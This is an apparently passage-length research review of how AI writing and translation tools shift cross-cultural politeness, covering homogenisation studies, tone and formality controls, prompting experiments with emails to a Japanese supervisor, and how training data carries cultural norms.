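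Suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 would mean identical. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that such scores can just reflect text length, but the risk is low here because the texts were about equally long.

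The suggestions moved Indians towards the unaided American style (an effect size of 0.22) more than they moved Americans towards the unaided Indian style (0.12). Both effects are small, and the Indians' heavier use of suggestions would explain part of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues count that heavier use as part of the finding. The same difference in use appeared in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of 149 people in which AI supplied 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans'.

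Of the four tasks, the leave request is the closest to politeness. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each email. It was right 82.9% of the time for unaided emails and 60% for assisted ones. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time, so the assisted emails had lost most of what distinguished the two groups. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to account for this, because across the four tasks the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

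The classifier had only 53 unaided and 65 assisted emails to learn from, and we can't tell from its failure which group's writing changed. The Indians may have written more like Americans, or both groups may have written more like GPT-4o. The model's most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which the researchers call generic. Such phrases fit GPT-4o's own house style at least as well as an American one. The researchers also didn't count hedges or apologies, so we don't know whether the Indian emails became more direct.

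Writing the text first and asking a model only to tidy it may not avoid the problem. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021 with three models' revisions of the same essays. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models changed the meaning more than the students had, and they shifted the essays in similar directions. The study covered argumentative essays, so it doesn't show how light edits affect politeness.

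### The homogenisation argument

These experiments concern single texts. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that as models become part of daily life, they risk making whole populations write and reason more alike. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which assisted text goes online, becomes training data, and strengthens the same tendency in later models.

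Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, turn the argument into mathematics. A writer prefers a style r but conforms to a shared model's style q to a degree λ between 0 and 1. Over time, the writer's style p settles at:

p = (1 − λ)r + λq

Their model covers many linguistic features, but this example uses only one, markers per 100 words. Suppose two writers prefer 10 and 6, the language model's style is 8, and λ is 0.9. The writers settle at 8.2 and 7.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 0.4.

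If developers keep retraining the model on what people write, its style drifts to the average of the writers' preferences, weighted by how much text each group supplies. If people who prefer 6 supply nine-tenths of the text, the model ends up at 6.4, the writer who prefers 10 at about 6.8, and the writer who prefers 6 at about 6.4. The gap between the writers is still 0.4, so in this theory retraining makes people no more alike than a fixed model would, as long as they all conform equally. It does move everyone towards the majority's norm, and the minority writer moves furthest.

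In the theory, personalised models can preserve differences between writers. Thejaswi and colleagues accept that some convergence is useful because shared conventions make text easier to understand. An American writing to a boss in Osaka might want the high-context draft. But each writer benefits from conforming, while the loss of variety affects everyone, so people may conform more than is good for them as a group.

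### Does the change last?

The theory assumes that the preferred style r never changes, so it predicts that someone who stopped using AI would go back to writing as before. It is unknown whether real people's politeness would revert in this way. Sakai and colleagues ran a single session and did not collect any unaided emails after the assisted ones.

People can keep using a chatbot's words after the conversation ends, at least briefly. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 players had noticed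 the pattern.

Yakura and colleagues also tracked "delve", a word early ChatGPT used often, in unscripted science and technology podcasts. Its use rose to about 44% above the expected level in the second year after ChatGPT's release, then fell to 15% below it. They suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI, while newer models also used it less. The use of other words, such as "meticulous", stayed above the expected level.

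There is little longer-term evidence. *When ChatGPT is gone*, a 2024 experiment with 61 students, found that the ideas of those who had used ChatGPT were still unusually alike 30 days after the experiment, but the study concerned creative content. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that people in real ChatGPT conversations adapt to the model's style about as much as they would to another person's. That makes it less likely that models have an unusual power to influence people's style. But this is only limited reassurance, because people do pick up habits from one another, and very large numbers of them are talking to the same few models.

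Politeness may be harder to shift than vocabulary. Saying "mug" has no social consequences, whereas a Japanese employee who stops apologising to the boss may get a reaction that makes them start again. That correction would weaken if the boss's other staff were all sending similar drafts and expectations changed as a result, a possibility Sakai and colleagues raise. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months, collect emails they wrote unaided before and after, and ask the recipients what they thought of the emails.

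### What a two-way effect means for defaults

The email experiment suggests that developers can't solve the problem just by making the default less Western, since the high-context draft moved Americans at least as far as the low-context draft moved the Japanese. In the invented example from earlier, Americans score 5, Japanese score 9 and everyone keeps 90% of the draft. A default of 5 suits the Americans and moves the Japanese by 3.6, a default of 9 does the reverse, and a default of 7 moves both groups by 1.8.

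Developers can fit drafts to the writer through cultural profiles or automatic adaptation, though this risks stereotyping. They can also try to get people to copy less of the AI's text. Before the writing began, Gao and colleagues showed some writers a chart of the AI's answers to questions about values, and the share of AI text fell from 36% to 24%. The chart made no significant difference when people had first answered the same questions themselves. The study didn't measure politeness.

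Shifts of equal size can do different amounts of harm. Sakai and colleagues suggest that extra politeness does an American little harm, while too little could offend a Japanese boss. That is plausible, but no boss read the emails. The high-context draft may do harm too, since Takahashi and Beebe noted that a regretful opening can sound abrupt to Americans.

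## How far do prompts and interface settings go?

If no single default suits both an American and a Japanese office, the easiest solution is to let users change the style themselves. The controls range from a button labelled "Friendly" to a system that asks the user questions before writing anything. They differ mainly in how much information they give the model about who is writing to whom.

### Tone buttons and formality switches

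Gmail's drafting tool, "Help me write", has buttons labelled "Formalize", "Friendly" and "Shorten", and users can also type requests such as "Make it more professional". ChatGPT has settings that carry over from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four that users can turn up or down: warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and the use of headers and lists. None of the four corresponds to apologising, hedging or respecting rank. At best, extra warmth would give a refusal the friendly opening used by the Americans in Takahashi and Beebe's study.

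ChatGPT users can also choose a personality. The one called "Professional" comes closest to a pragmatic norm because, in languages that mark formality in the verb, it uses forms suitable for the workplace. But OpenAI warns that a personality doesn't control everything ChatGPT writes. An email draft follows the user's instructions and the context instead, so someone who selects "Professional" can't rely on it to set the tone of an email to a boss in Osaka. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a hidden translation tool* lists four preset styles in ChatGPT's separate translation tool: more fluent, more business formal, suitable for a child, and suitable for an academic audience.

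The translation service DeepL has a formality menu for ten languages. According to DeepL, the German setting chooses between *Sie* and *du*, the formal and informal words for "you", and changes related words to match. The Japanese setting switches between the polite and plain styles, which DeepL says can change verb endings, pronouns and noun prefixes, and add or remove honorifics.

A switch like this handles little more than the part of politeness that grammar makes compulsory. "I can't come on Friday" is *kin'yōbi wa ikenai* in the plain style and *kin'yōbi wa ikemasen* in the polite one, and both are flat refusals. Neither contains the apology or vague excuse that a Japanese employee would probably add. The user also has to know which setting is right, and the plain style isn't necessarily rude. DeepL lists academic papers, news articles and chats with friends among the uses of the plain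 style.

### Where the switches came from

Researchers built such switches into translation models before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 Nadejde and colleagues released CoCoA-MT, a dataset of English sentences that each have a formal and an informal translation. According to *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024), it covers German, Spanish, Italian, French, Dutch, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi, with around 1,000 examples per language. Annotators marked the phrases that make each translation formal or informal, so a program can score a model's output by searching for those phrases.

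IWSLT, a yearly conference on spoken-language translation, ran a shared task on formality the same year. *Sockeye 3* (2022), a paper on a translation toolkit, describes one approach to the task. It adds a tag to the start of each English sentence to indicate the formality of its translation, then fine-tunes a general translation model on these tagged examples mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. Accuracy, averaged over formal and informal requests, ranged from 66.5% for Hindi to 76% for Japanese. A model that ignored the tag would average 50%. General translation quality barely changed.

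*Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that training on both the formal and informal versions of the same sentence helps more than training on one version each of twice as many sentences. The model's formal and informal outputs then shared more wording, which suggests that it was changing only the formality.

Users of these systems only picked a setting, but the setting worked because training had given the tag a meaning. Richer controls also depend on training, though the dependence is harder to see.

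### Describing the situation in words

Current models can adjust the formality of a translation from a plain-language instruction, without a special tag. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) tested free-text instructions about a translation's purpose across more than 50 languages. In one example, a model translated "I am glad that you agree" into French with the formal *vous*. When the instruction described a sarcastic message between two friends, the model switched to *tu* and opened with "Ah, super".

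Merx and colleagues also reused CoCoA-MT, replacing the formality tag with a description of the situation. Models reached 96% of the accuracy they had with the explicit tag. For strangers online, they used informal pronouns in German but formal verbs in Japanese, so a user who doesn't know which level is right can leave that choice to the model.

The study's main measure was "adaptedness", a score from 0 to 100 for how well a translation suits the purpose given in the instruction. For Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, instructions raised the average from 74.2 to 85.4 across French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Providing five example translations of similar sentences raised it by only 2.9 points. The gains were largest in conversation and social media and smallest in how-to texts, which depend less on the relationship between writer and reader.

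Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave these scores. Its agreement with native speakers ranged from strong in French (a correlation of 0.82) to moderate in Khmer (0.54). Gemini also received the instruction, so a high adaptedness score means that the translation followed the instruction, but the instruction could still be wrong for the reader.

Some products store instructions and apply them to every draft. In Outlook, users can describe how they like to write, and the sample instruction in Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* is for short, direct emails in a friendly tone, signed with a first name. That instruction would suit an email to a Japanese boss poorly, because it describes only the writer's preferences, and politeness also depends on the reader. Gmail's automatic personalisation has the same limitation, because it uses the user's other emails to match their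 style.

An instruction for a single email can take account of the reader. Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, suggests asking Microsoft's assistant to match a named colleague's tone. That might work well between American equals but could go badly in Japanese, where a junior who apologised as seldom as a manager would sound presumptuous.

DeepL accepts up to ten free-text instructions of 300 characters each, but it applies them passage by passage while translating. DeepL says this suits word choice and tone, and warns against instructions that reorder an argument or otherwise depend on the whole text. Turning an American refusal into a Japanese one requires such reordering, because the apology has to move to the front.

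### Five emails to a Japanese supervisor

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested how far a prompt can move a whole email towards Japanese norms. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor. They asked for two more days to finish a report, declined an after-hours work event, disagreed with an unrealistic timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data, and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts:

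- The bare prompt just asked for a translation into Japanese.
- The audience prompt gave the model the role of an experienced business translator, explained that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, natural tone.
- The etiquette prompt added a paragraph of rules. It covered job titles, honorifics, stock openings and closings, full names in signatures, indirectness, and the need to apologise when imposing on a superior.

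The greeting and signature show the effect most clearly. The names below are invented, but the pattern is the one the researchers found.

| Version | Greeting | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| English original | Dear Kenji | Emily |
| Bare prompt | Kenji-san | Emily |
| Audience prompt | Tanaka-san | Carter |
| Etiquette prompt | Tanaka-kachō (Section Chief Tanaka) | Emily Carter |

With the bare prompt, GPT-4.5 attached an honorific to a first name, which mixes the conventions of the two cultures. The model had evidently learned the surname convention, because it used surnames with the audience prompt, which didn't mention them. The job title and the full signature are weaker evidence of what it had learned, since the etiquette prompt had asked for both.

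Tenzer and colleagues analysed the rest of the wording using a speech-act coding scheme developed by the linguists House and Kádár. Tenzer trained a native Japanese speaker, who labelled every relevant expression in the 15 translations. The counts below are totals over the five emails.

| Expressions | English | Bare | Audience | Etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing around "I", "you", "we" or people in general | 34 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
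| Downgraders, which soften ("I believe", honorific passives) | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Upgraders, which intensify ("terribly sorry") | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Apology before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Securing agreement in advance, as by early thanks | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers predicted that each richer prompt would bring the emails closer to Japanese norms in six categories. They report that this happened in four: forms of address, whose perspective a sentence takes, upgraders, and supporting moves such as an opening apology. Results for downgraders were mixed, and directness hardly changed.

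"Four out of six" is a generous reading of the table. The bare prompt had already removed the English pronouns, as almost any Japanese sentence would, so the richer prompts had almost none left to remove. Upgraders rose sharply with the audience prompt and then fell slightly. The clearest conclusion is that most of the change came from describing the reader rather than from the additional rules.

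The failure on directness is the most interesting because the etiquette prompt explicitly described Japanese communication as often indirect. House and Kádár's scale runs from 1 for an outright statement ("I'm asking you to...") to 5 for a mild hint. The coded expressions averaged 2.7 for the English emails, 3.2 for the bare prompt, 3.0 for the audience prompt and 2.2 for the etiquette prompt. Each set had only four to six of these expressions, so the differences mean little, but there is no sign of the predicted move towards hints.

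A likely reason is that the task was translation. A translator can change a name or add an apology and still convey everything in the original, but turning "I won't be able to attend" into a hint leaves out what the sender said. A model that wrote the Japanese email from scratch, knowing only the sender's goal, might be more indirect, but the study didn't test this.

Even adding an apology can change the message. In the original, an American asks for more time on a report that is late because of an out-of-date dashboard, which a colleague is responsible for. The translation produced with the etiquette prompt added *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as self-deprecation, a Japanese way of softening a request, but it is also an admission of fault that the American hadn't made. A sender who can't read Japanese wouldn't know the admission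 was there.

Interfaces could help by showing users their options. In February 2026, Google Translate began offering alternative translations with tips on when to use each (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*). Users can also ask about their own situation or how something is said in a particular country. The sender still chooses the wording, but at least learns that there are alternatives.

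### Small gains and missing comparisons

Tenzer and colleagues then had 50 native Japanese speakers rate all 15 translations without seeing the English. On scales from 1 to 7, the raters judged how well an email's politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and how willing they would be to go along with it.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 5.52 | 5.41 |
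| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The audience and etiquette prompts both scored higher than the bare prompt on appropriateness, and the etiquette prompt also scored higher than the bare prompt on willingness to comply. The differences between the audience and etiquette prompts could be due to chance. Tenzer and colleagues conclude that users who know little about the other culture can still get much of the benefit from a short description of the reader.

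The full gain for these emails is real but small, at 0.31 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. The bare translations averaged 5.52, well above the midpoint of 4, even though they addressed a Japanese supervisor by first name. This suggests that managers don't routinely take offence at machine translations, though an occasional email might still offend without showing up in the average.

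It is hard to know how much room for improvement there was, because the raters never saw an email by a professional translator or a Japanese employee. If such an email would score 5.9, the etiquette prompt closed most of the gap. If it would score 6.6, the prompt closed less than a third of it. The study didn't include a model trained on Japanese business emails either, so it can't tell us whether training would do better than prompting. (Researchers have compared the two for Persian *taarof*.)

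Fifty raters are enough to measure the quality of 15 texts quite precisely, but five emails are too few to represent office life. GPT-4.5 translated each email only once per prompt, so a single unlucky phrase could account for much of a 0.2-point difference. The raters' answers on politeness, directness and formality were also almost interchangeable (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that peaks at 1, was 0.97). They seem to have given an overall impression, so we can't tell from the ratings whether anyone minded that the prompts failed to produce indirectness.

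The audience prompt also combined the reader's culture, the difference in rank, and an explicit request for politeness. Writing to one's boss calls for more politeness in any culture. A prompt that mentioned the boss but not Japan would have separated the effect of rank from that of culture.

Tenzer and colleagues acknowledge that their study used a small set of emails, one model, and one language pair, and relied on what people said they would do. They want field experiments with live communication, as well as studies of other kinds of text, such as chat messages and performance reviews, and of languages with less training data. They suspect that prompts might help weaker models even more than GPT-4.5. But in Merx and colleagues' results, larger models gained more from instructions than small ones did.

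### A setting now and better training later

Based on their results, Tenzer and colleagues recommend that software makers add a visible "culture-aware" option to translation and writing tools now. Meanwhile, they want researchers to work towards models whose training data and objectives reflect pragmatic differences between cultures, so that good behaviour doesn't depend on a setting.

They offer three design principles for the first part. The first is to put cultural sensitivity options where people can find them in the interface, since users who need help with etiquette are unlikely to write elaborate prompts. A toggle or drop-down menu could add the necessary text for them.

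The second option is to let users choose and adjust cultural profiles. A "Japanese workplace" profile might ensure honorifics and indirect phrasing, while a "U.S. workplace" profile would favour clarity and directness. A profile can control more than a tone button can, including forms of address, openings, apologies and closings. But a profile based only on country would be too coarse, because Henstock found that Japanese refusals vary with the other person's rank. Users would also have to specify rank, and Tenzer and colleagues tested only emails to a superior.

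Their third principle is caution with default translations. It applies both to users, who should state the audience and check the tone, and to developers who build agents or live translation on top of a model. In a live call, nobody has time to check a translation before the other person hears it, so the developer's choice of default matters more there than in email.

The second part of the proposal rests on the claim that short cues work by getting a model to use what it has already learned. The phrase "a Japanese supervisor" contains no information about Japanese etiquette. It helps only because GPT-4.5 had already learned a good deal about how Japanese employees write to supervisors and wasn't using it. The same kind of cue would help much less for a language and culture with little training data. Tenzer and colleagues expect such cases to need long, explicit instructions or a model with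 richer cultural training.

They didn't test this, but Merx and colleagues' study gives it some support. With Gemma 3 27B, instructions raised adaptedness by 20 to 28 points in Arabic and Japanese, which have plenty of training data and elaborate ways of marking social distinctions. The gain was 13 to 16 points in French, Italian and Dutch, whose grammar marks fewer of them. Instructions barely helped in Gujarati and Zulu, which have very little training data.

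Longer prompts may not help a model that is weak in the language. When Merx and colleagues gave instructions to the smallest Gemma model, its rate of outright failure in Javanese rose from 7% to 45.5%, often because it answered in Indonesian. Fine-tuning it on a larger model's translations reduced the rate to 4%. These failures concern basic command of Javanese more than etiquette, but a model needs that command to write politely.

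Someone also has to write the instructions. Tenzer and colleagues refined theirs with help from three prompt-writing experts and two native speakers with expertise in Japanese business communication. Software companies are probably least likely to commission a detailed etiquette prompt for the languages that most need one.

### Asking before writing

A profile can't supply facts about a particular exchange, such as whether the boss already knows about a problem, but the system can ask for them. Copilot in Outlook writes a first draft, asks about the goal, audience and tone, and revises the draft as the user answers. Vargas gives no evidence on whether this makes emails more appropriate.

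In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) put two small trained modules in front of the language model that writes the reply. The Context Reader lists the facts that bear on the reply and labels each one observed, inferred or unknown. The Gap Policy decides whether the system needs to ask the user one question before replying. The model that writes the reply is unchanged and receives the list and any answer in its prompt.

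Suppose a professor emails a student asking them to present on Thursday, and the student wants help declining. The email makes their relationship clear but doesn't show whether the student had already agreed to present. The system should ask, because breaking a promise calls for a bigger apology than turning down a new request. It shouldn't ask which room the seminar is in, because that wouldn't change the refusal.

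Zhong and Hachisuka trained both modules from Qwen3 8B on matched pairs of synthetic scenarios. One version of each scenario contained all the relevant information, and the other was identical except that it left out one decisive fact. The right action was to proceed with the first and ask about the second. The pairing discourages the modules from asking every time, or just because a message is long or on a sensitive topic.

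Native speakers ranked three anonymous replies to each of ten scenarios, with 1 as the best. The same writing model wrote the "Direct" replies without help and the "Rule" replies with a general instruction to consider the relationship, channel and tone. Nine Chinese speakers judged replies in Chinese, and three Japanese speakers judged replies to matched scenarios in Japanese.

| | Chinese: average rank | Chinese: ranked first | Japanese: average rank | Japanese: ranked first |
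|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 16% | 1.87 | 30% |
| Rule | 2.08 | 33% | 2.17 | 30% |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 51% | 1.97 | 40% |

PragAlign clearly won in Chinese in both simple and complex scenarios, and eight of the nine raters gave it the best average rank. When it lost, raters usually preferred a shorter reply or one that set clearer boundaries.

In Japanese, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. PragAlign came first most often, but it also came last in 37% of cases, compared with 17% for the direct replies. None of the three raters ranked it best on average. Three people are far too few to show whether the method works in Japanese. The Chinese and Japanese groups had the same favourite in five of the ten scenarios, not much more than the three or so expected if each group chose at random among the three replies.

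The Chinese result doesn't show that the trained modules are necessary. When PragAlign asked a question, the writing model received an extra fact that the other two versions never got, and that fact alone could have improved the reply. Zhong and Hachisuka did not include a fairer comparison, such as an ordinary model instructed to ask one question if something important is missing.

PragAlign adds facts about the particular case, such as the student's answer that they had promised to present. The writing model still needs knowledge of how a student in Tokyo apologises to a professor for breaking a promise. The study did not test writing across cultures, since everyone judged replies in their own language and the researchers deliberately avoided inferring the right reply from a cultural label.

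## What happens to cultural norms in the training data?

A short prompt can only draw on norms that a model has already learned, and training in a language doesn't guarantee that it has learned them. A model can be trained on a vast amount of Japanese text that contains few examples of someone refusing a boss's request. Which norms it learns depends on what people put online, which parts of it developers keep, and who judges the model's answers afterwards.

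### What web text records

Most pretraining text is public writing, such as news, encyclopedias and forums. It has few direct examples of how people refuse a boss's request, because they usually do so in speech or private email, which web crawlers can't collect. The web also contains etiquette guides, dialogue in novels and complaints about rude colleagues, so a model can learn politeness norms from it, but largely from second-hand accounts and fiction.

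The type of text affects even the grammar in a model's training data. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) looked at 100 Wikipedia articles each in Japanese and Korean and found mostly neutral verbs and pronouns, without honorific distinctions. A model trained on all of Japanese Wikipedia could therefore still learn little about how to address a superior at work.

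Anyone writing about a person in Hindi or Bengali must choose whether to use honorific forms. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with respect and *vah chikitsak hai* without. In one study, GPT-4o labeled the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language and found honorific forms in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. Gods, famous people and old people were more likely to receive them, while villains, children and foreigners were less likely. Hindi articles used honorifics for about 82% of men but only 68% of women. In Bengali the figures were 88% and 85%.

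To test whether these patterns reappear in models, Mukherjee and colleagues gave six models descriptions of subjects, including their age, gender and fame. The models wrote a paragraph about each subject in Hindi or Bengali, or wrote one in English and translated it. Some of the pattern reappeared. GPT-4o generally used honorifics for gods and elders, and it followed Wikipedia more closely when the description included a name. But the models' overall rates of honorific use differed from Wikipedia's and from each other's, and the researchers rejected their hypothesis that models mirror Wikipedia.

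They also report that most models overuse honorifics in Bengali, but their comparison swaps the Wikipedia figures for Hindi and Bengali, so the excess may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4o's honorific rate when translating paragraphs about named subjects into Hindi was 56.1%, which is low compared with either Wikipedia figure.

Models learn from far more than Wikipedia, so it's not surprising that they don't match it exactly. An exact match wouldn't be ideal, because a model that copied Hindi Wikipedia would show women less respect than men.

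### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining scores a model's predictions by their loss, which for a text of N tokens (words or parts of words) is:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Training lowers this number. Nothing in the formula concerns politeness, and the model does best by matching how often each wording follows each context.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 English emails declining an invitation. Americans wrote 950 of them, and 10% of those open with an apology. Japanese employees wrote the other 50, and 80% of those open with one. If nothing in the emails shows who wrote them, the model can at best predict an apology 13.5% of the time, which is close to the American rate but far below the Japanese one. If every email shows who is writing to whom, the model can learn the two rates separately. A model can therefore learn a rare norm if the surrounding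 text identifies whose norm it is, but otherwise its predictions will mostly reflect the common one.

This can be measured in British and American English, since spellings are easier to count than politeness norms. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched six pretraining datasets for 1,813 pairs of equivalent British and American forms. Depending on the dataset, the American form accounted for 73% to 87% of spellings and 61% to 75% of vocabulary. They then gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. All ten assigned a higher probability to the American version, even when both versions had the same number of tokens.

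Language models predict text in less common varieties of a language less accurately. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine models on problems written in Standard American English and on versions in African American English. Their average loss was 0.56 higher on the African American English versions, which means that, on average, they gave each token a little over half the probability they gave tokens in the Standard American English versions.

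Yang also calculated how each text would change a model's weights if the model trained on it. The two versions of a problem would change the weights in less similar directions (0.35, where 1 means identical) than two unrelated problems in Standard American English would (0.57). This suggests that wording, as well as content, strongly affects what a model learns. Politeness also depends on wording, so what a model learns about refusing in one variety may carry over poorly to another. Yang didn't train any models, so this remains a guess.

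### Does the objective make translations literal?

Machine translations often follow the original too closely. The evidence in *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to a cause other than the training objective, although a model that earns credit token by token might learn to translate word by word.

In one study, five models translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, and three expert translators marked the unnatural passages. On average, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones had unnatural wording in more than a fifth of their text. Yet the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B tended to assign lower probabilities to the unnatural translations. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is lower for more probable wording. For one German phrase, the literal translation "gain more quality of life" had a perplexity of 620.5,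 against 27.6 for "improve the quality of life".

Next-token prediction on ordinary text therefore favours the natural wording. The literalness seems to come from the fine-tuning examples. The translators found the same fault in 40% of the English–Chinese training examples they checked and 34% of the German–English ones. Polishing the examples or filtering out unnatural ones made the resulting models translate more naturally. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it rewards literal translation only when the examples are literal.

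Asking for a natural style of translation didn't reliably help. In one comparison, it raised GPT-4's share of unnatural translations from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 to polish its own translation worked much better, cutting the share from 43% to 25%.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the faults concerned idiom rather than politeness. Still, the result may help explain why GPT-4.5's translated emails to a Japanese supervisor stayed direct. If being asked to translate makes a model write too literally, it might work better to ask for a translation first and then for a rewrite in the style of a Japanese employee, which Tenzer and colleagues didn't try.

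### The culture funnel

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked for cultural content at every stage of training. The study comes from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and covers 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. Cohere's model Command A labeled each sample with a cultural tag, subject, task and place, and a separate program identified the language. The main cultural tags come from *Hire Your Anthropologist!* by AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who criticize many tests for treating culture as static facts.

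| Tag | Covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts and traditions | Why a festival matters |
| Preference | Values and opinions | A view on Brexit |
| Dynamics | How people act and speak in a situation | Writing a formal email to a boss in Korea |
| Bias | Stereotypes | Guessing from nationality which guest was rude |
| General culture | Looser references | Adding up a wedding budget in rupees |

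The share of samples with any of these tags drops sharply after pretraining:

| Dataset | Use | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | SFT, with prompts from a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training, from a similar community | 50.3% |
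| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a decline in the share of cultural content at each successive stage, but that share is larger in the preference data than in the instruction data. Real users in ShareLM bring up culture about twice as often as it appears in the instruction data.

A change in subject matter explains roughly 30 of the 53 points lost between CulturaX and Dolci. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci samples and almost none of CulturaX. If each subject in Dolci had the same cultural share as in CulturaX, Dolci's overall share would be about 35%. The other 23 points come from lower cultural shares within subjects. In general-interest text, for example, the share falls from 74% to 28%.

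Some of that second loss may come from how it was measured. Command A was given whole web pages from CulturaX but only the user's side of the post-training data, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line request is.

The researchers checked the tags against the judgments of three native speakers per language, using 100 prompts from Aya. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Command A's agreement with the majority of the annotators on the cultural tag ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. The annotators didn't agree much with one another either (0.24 to 0.57). Agreement on places was much higher. The individual percentages for culture are therefore rough, but tagging errors would have to be strongly biased in one direction to create the fall from 65% to 12% if there were no real decline.

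### More languages, but not more culture

Much of the cultural content comes from a few places. India ranked first in both CulturaX and Dolci, and the top 50 places in CulturaX included only one country each from Africa, North America and South America. India's lead may be partly due to the sampling, because India has many languages and the researchers took the same number of documents from every language except English.

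One country can also dominate the data in a language. Of the Portuguese-language cultural samples with an identifiable place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. Of the equivalent Spanish-language samples, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico. A model trained on such data may treat one country's manners as the norm for everyone who speaks the language.

When the researchers added languages to a dataset one by one, starting with the largest, the number of places kept growing but the cultural share soon levelled off. The share depends more on how developers gather the data than on how many languages they include. Translating mathematics problems into Korean, for example, adds Korean text without adding information about Korea. Aya has a high share because people in many language communities wrote its prompts themselves.

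Some older instruction datasets contained very little text in languages other than English. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports nine Japanese samples among the roughly 1.46 million in UltraChat. A model trained on UltraChat would have had to learn nearly all its Japanese politeness norms from pretraining.

### Facts or manners?

The tagged material may contain very little about how to speak. Knowledge and general culture are the largest categories in every dataset. Norms of speaking would fall under the "dynamics" tag, but Sahu and colleagues do not report its overall share, and the tag also covers other behaviour, such as choosing a wedding gift.

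Command A tagged 95% of translation requests as cultural, but its instructions counted the translation of any book passage as general culture. It tagged 33% of requests for emails and messages and 11% of those for business communication. These figures include facts and passing references as well as norms, so the 12% for Dolci is a poor measure of how often a model sees a culturally appropriate refusal.

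The tags record only explicit references to culture, so they miss norms that a text follows without mentioning. A request for help turning down a manager's invitation names no country, so Command A would probably mark it as having no cultural content, but the reply still has to follow some culture's way of refusing. If nearly all such replies in the data open with enthusiasm and a quick "sorry", the model learns this as the default way to refuse. These untagged replies could affect a model's manners more than all the tagged samples do.

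### Labelling what is there

Sahu and colleagues then tested whether labels could help a model learn from scarce cultural data. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, which gave 3.1 million examples. They fine-tuned the base version of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model, on these examples with and without markers.

The markers are short labels for details such as the cultural tag, place and subject. They come after the prompt and again before the answer. The researchers removed the prompt's markers from half the examples and dropped other markers at random, so that the model learned to supply them itself instead of relying on the user.

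| Test | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country) | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 41.3% | 47.3% |
| GMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural facts) | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1% | 55.1% |

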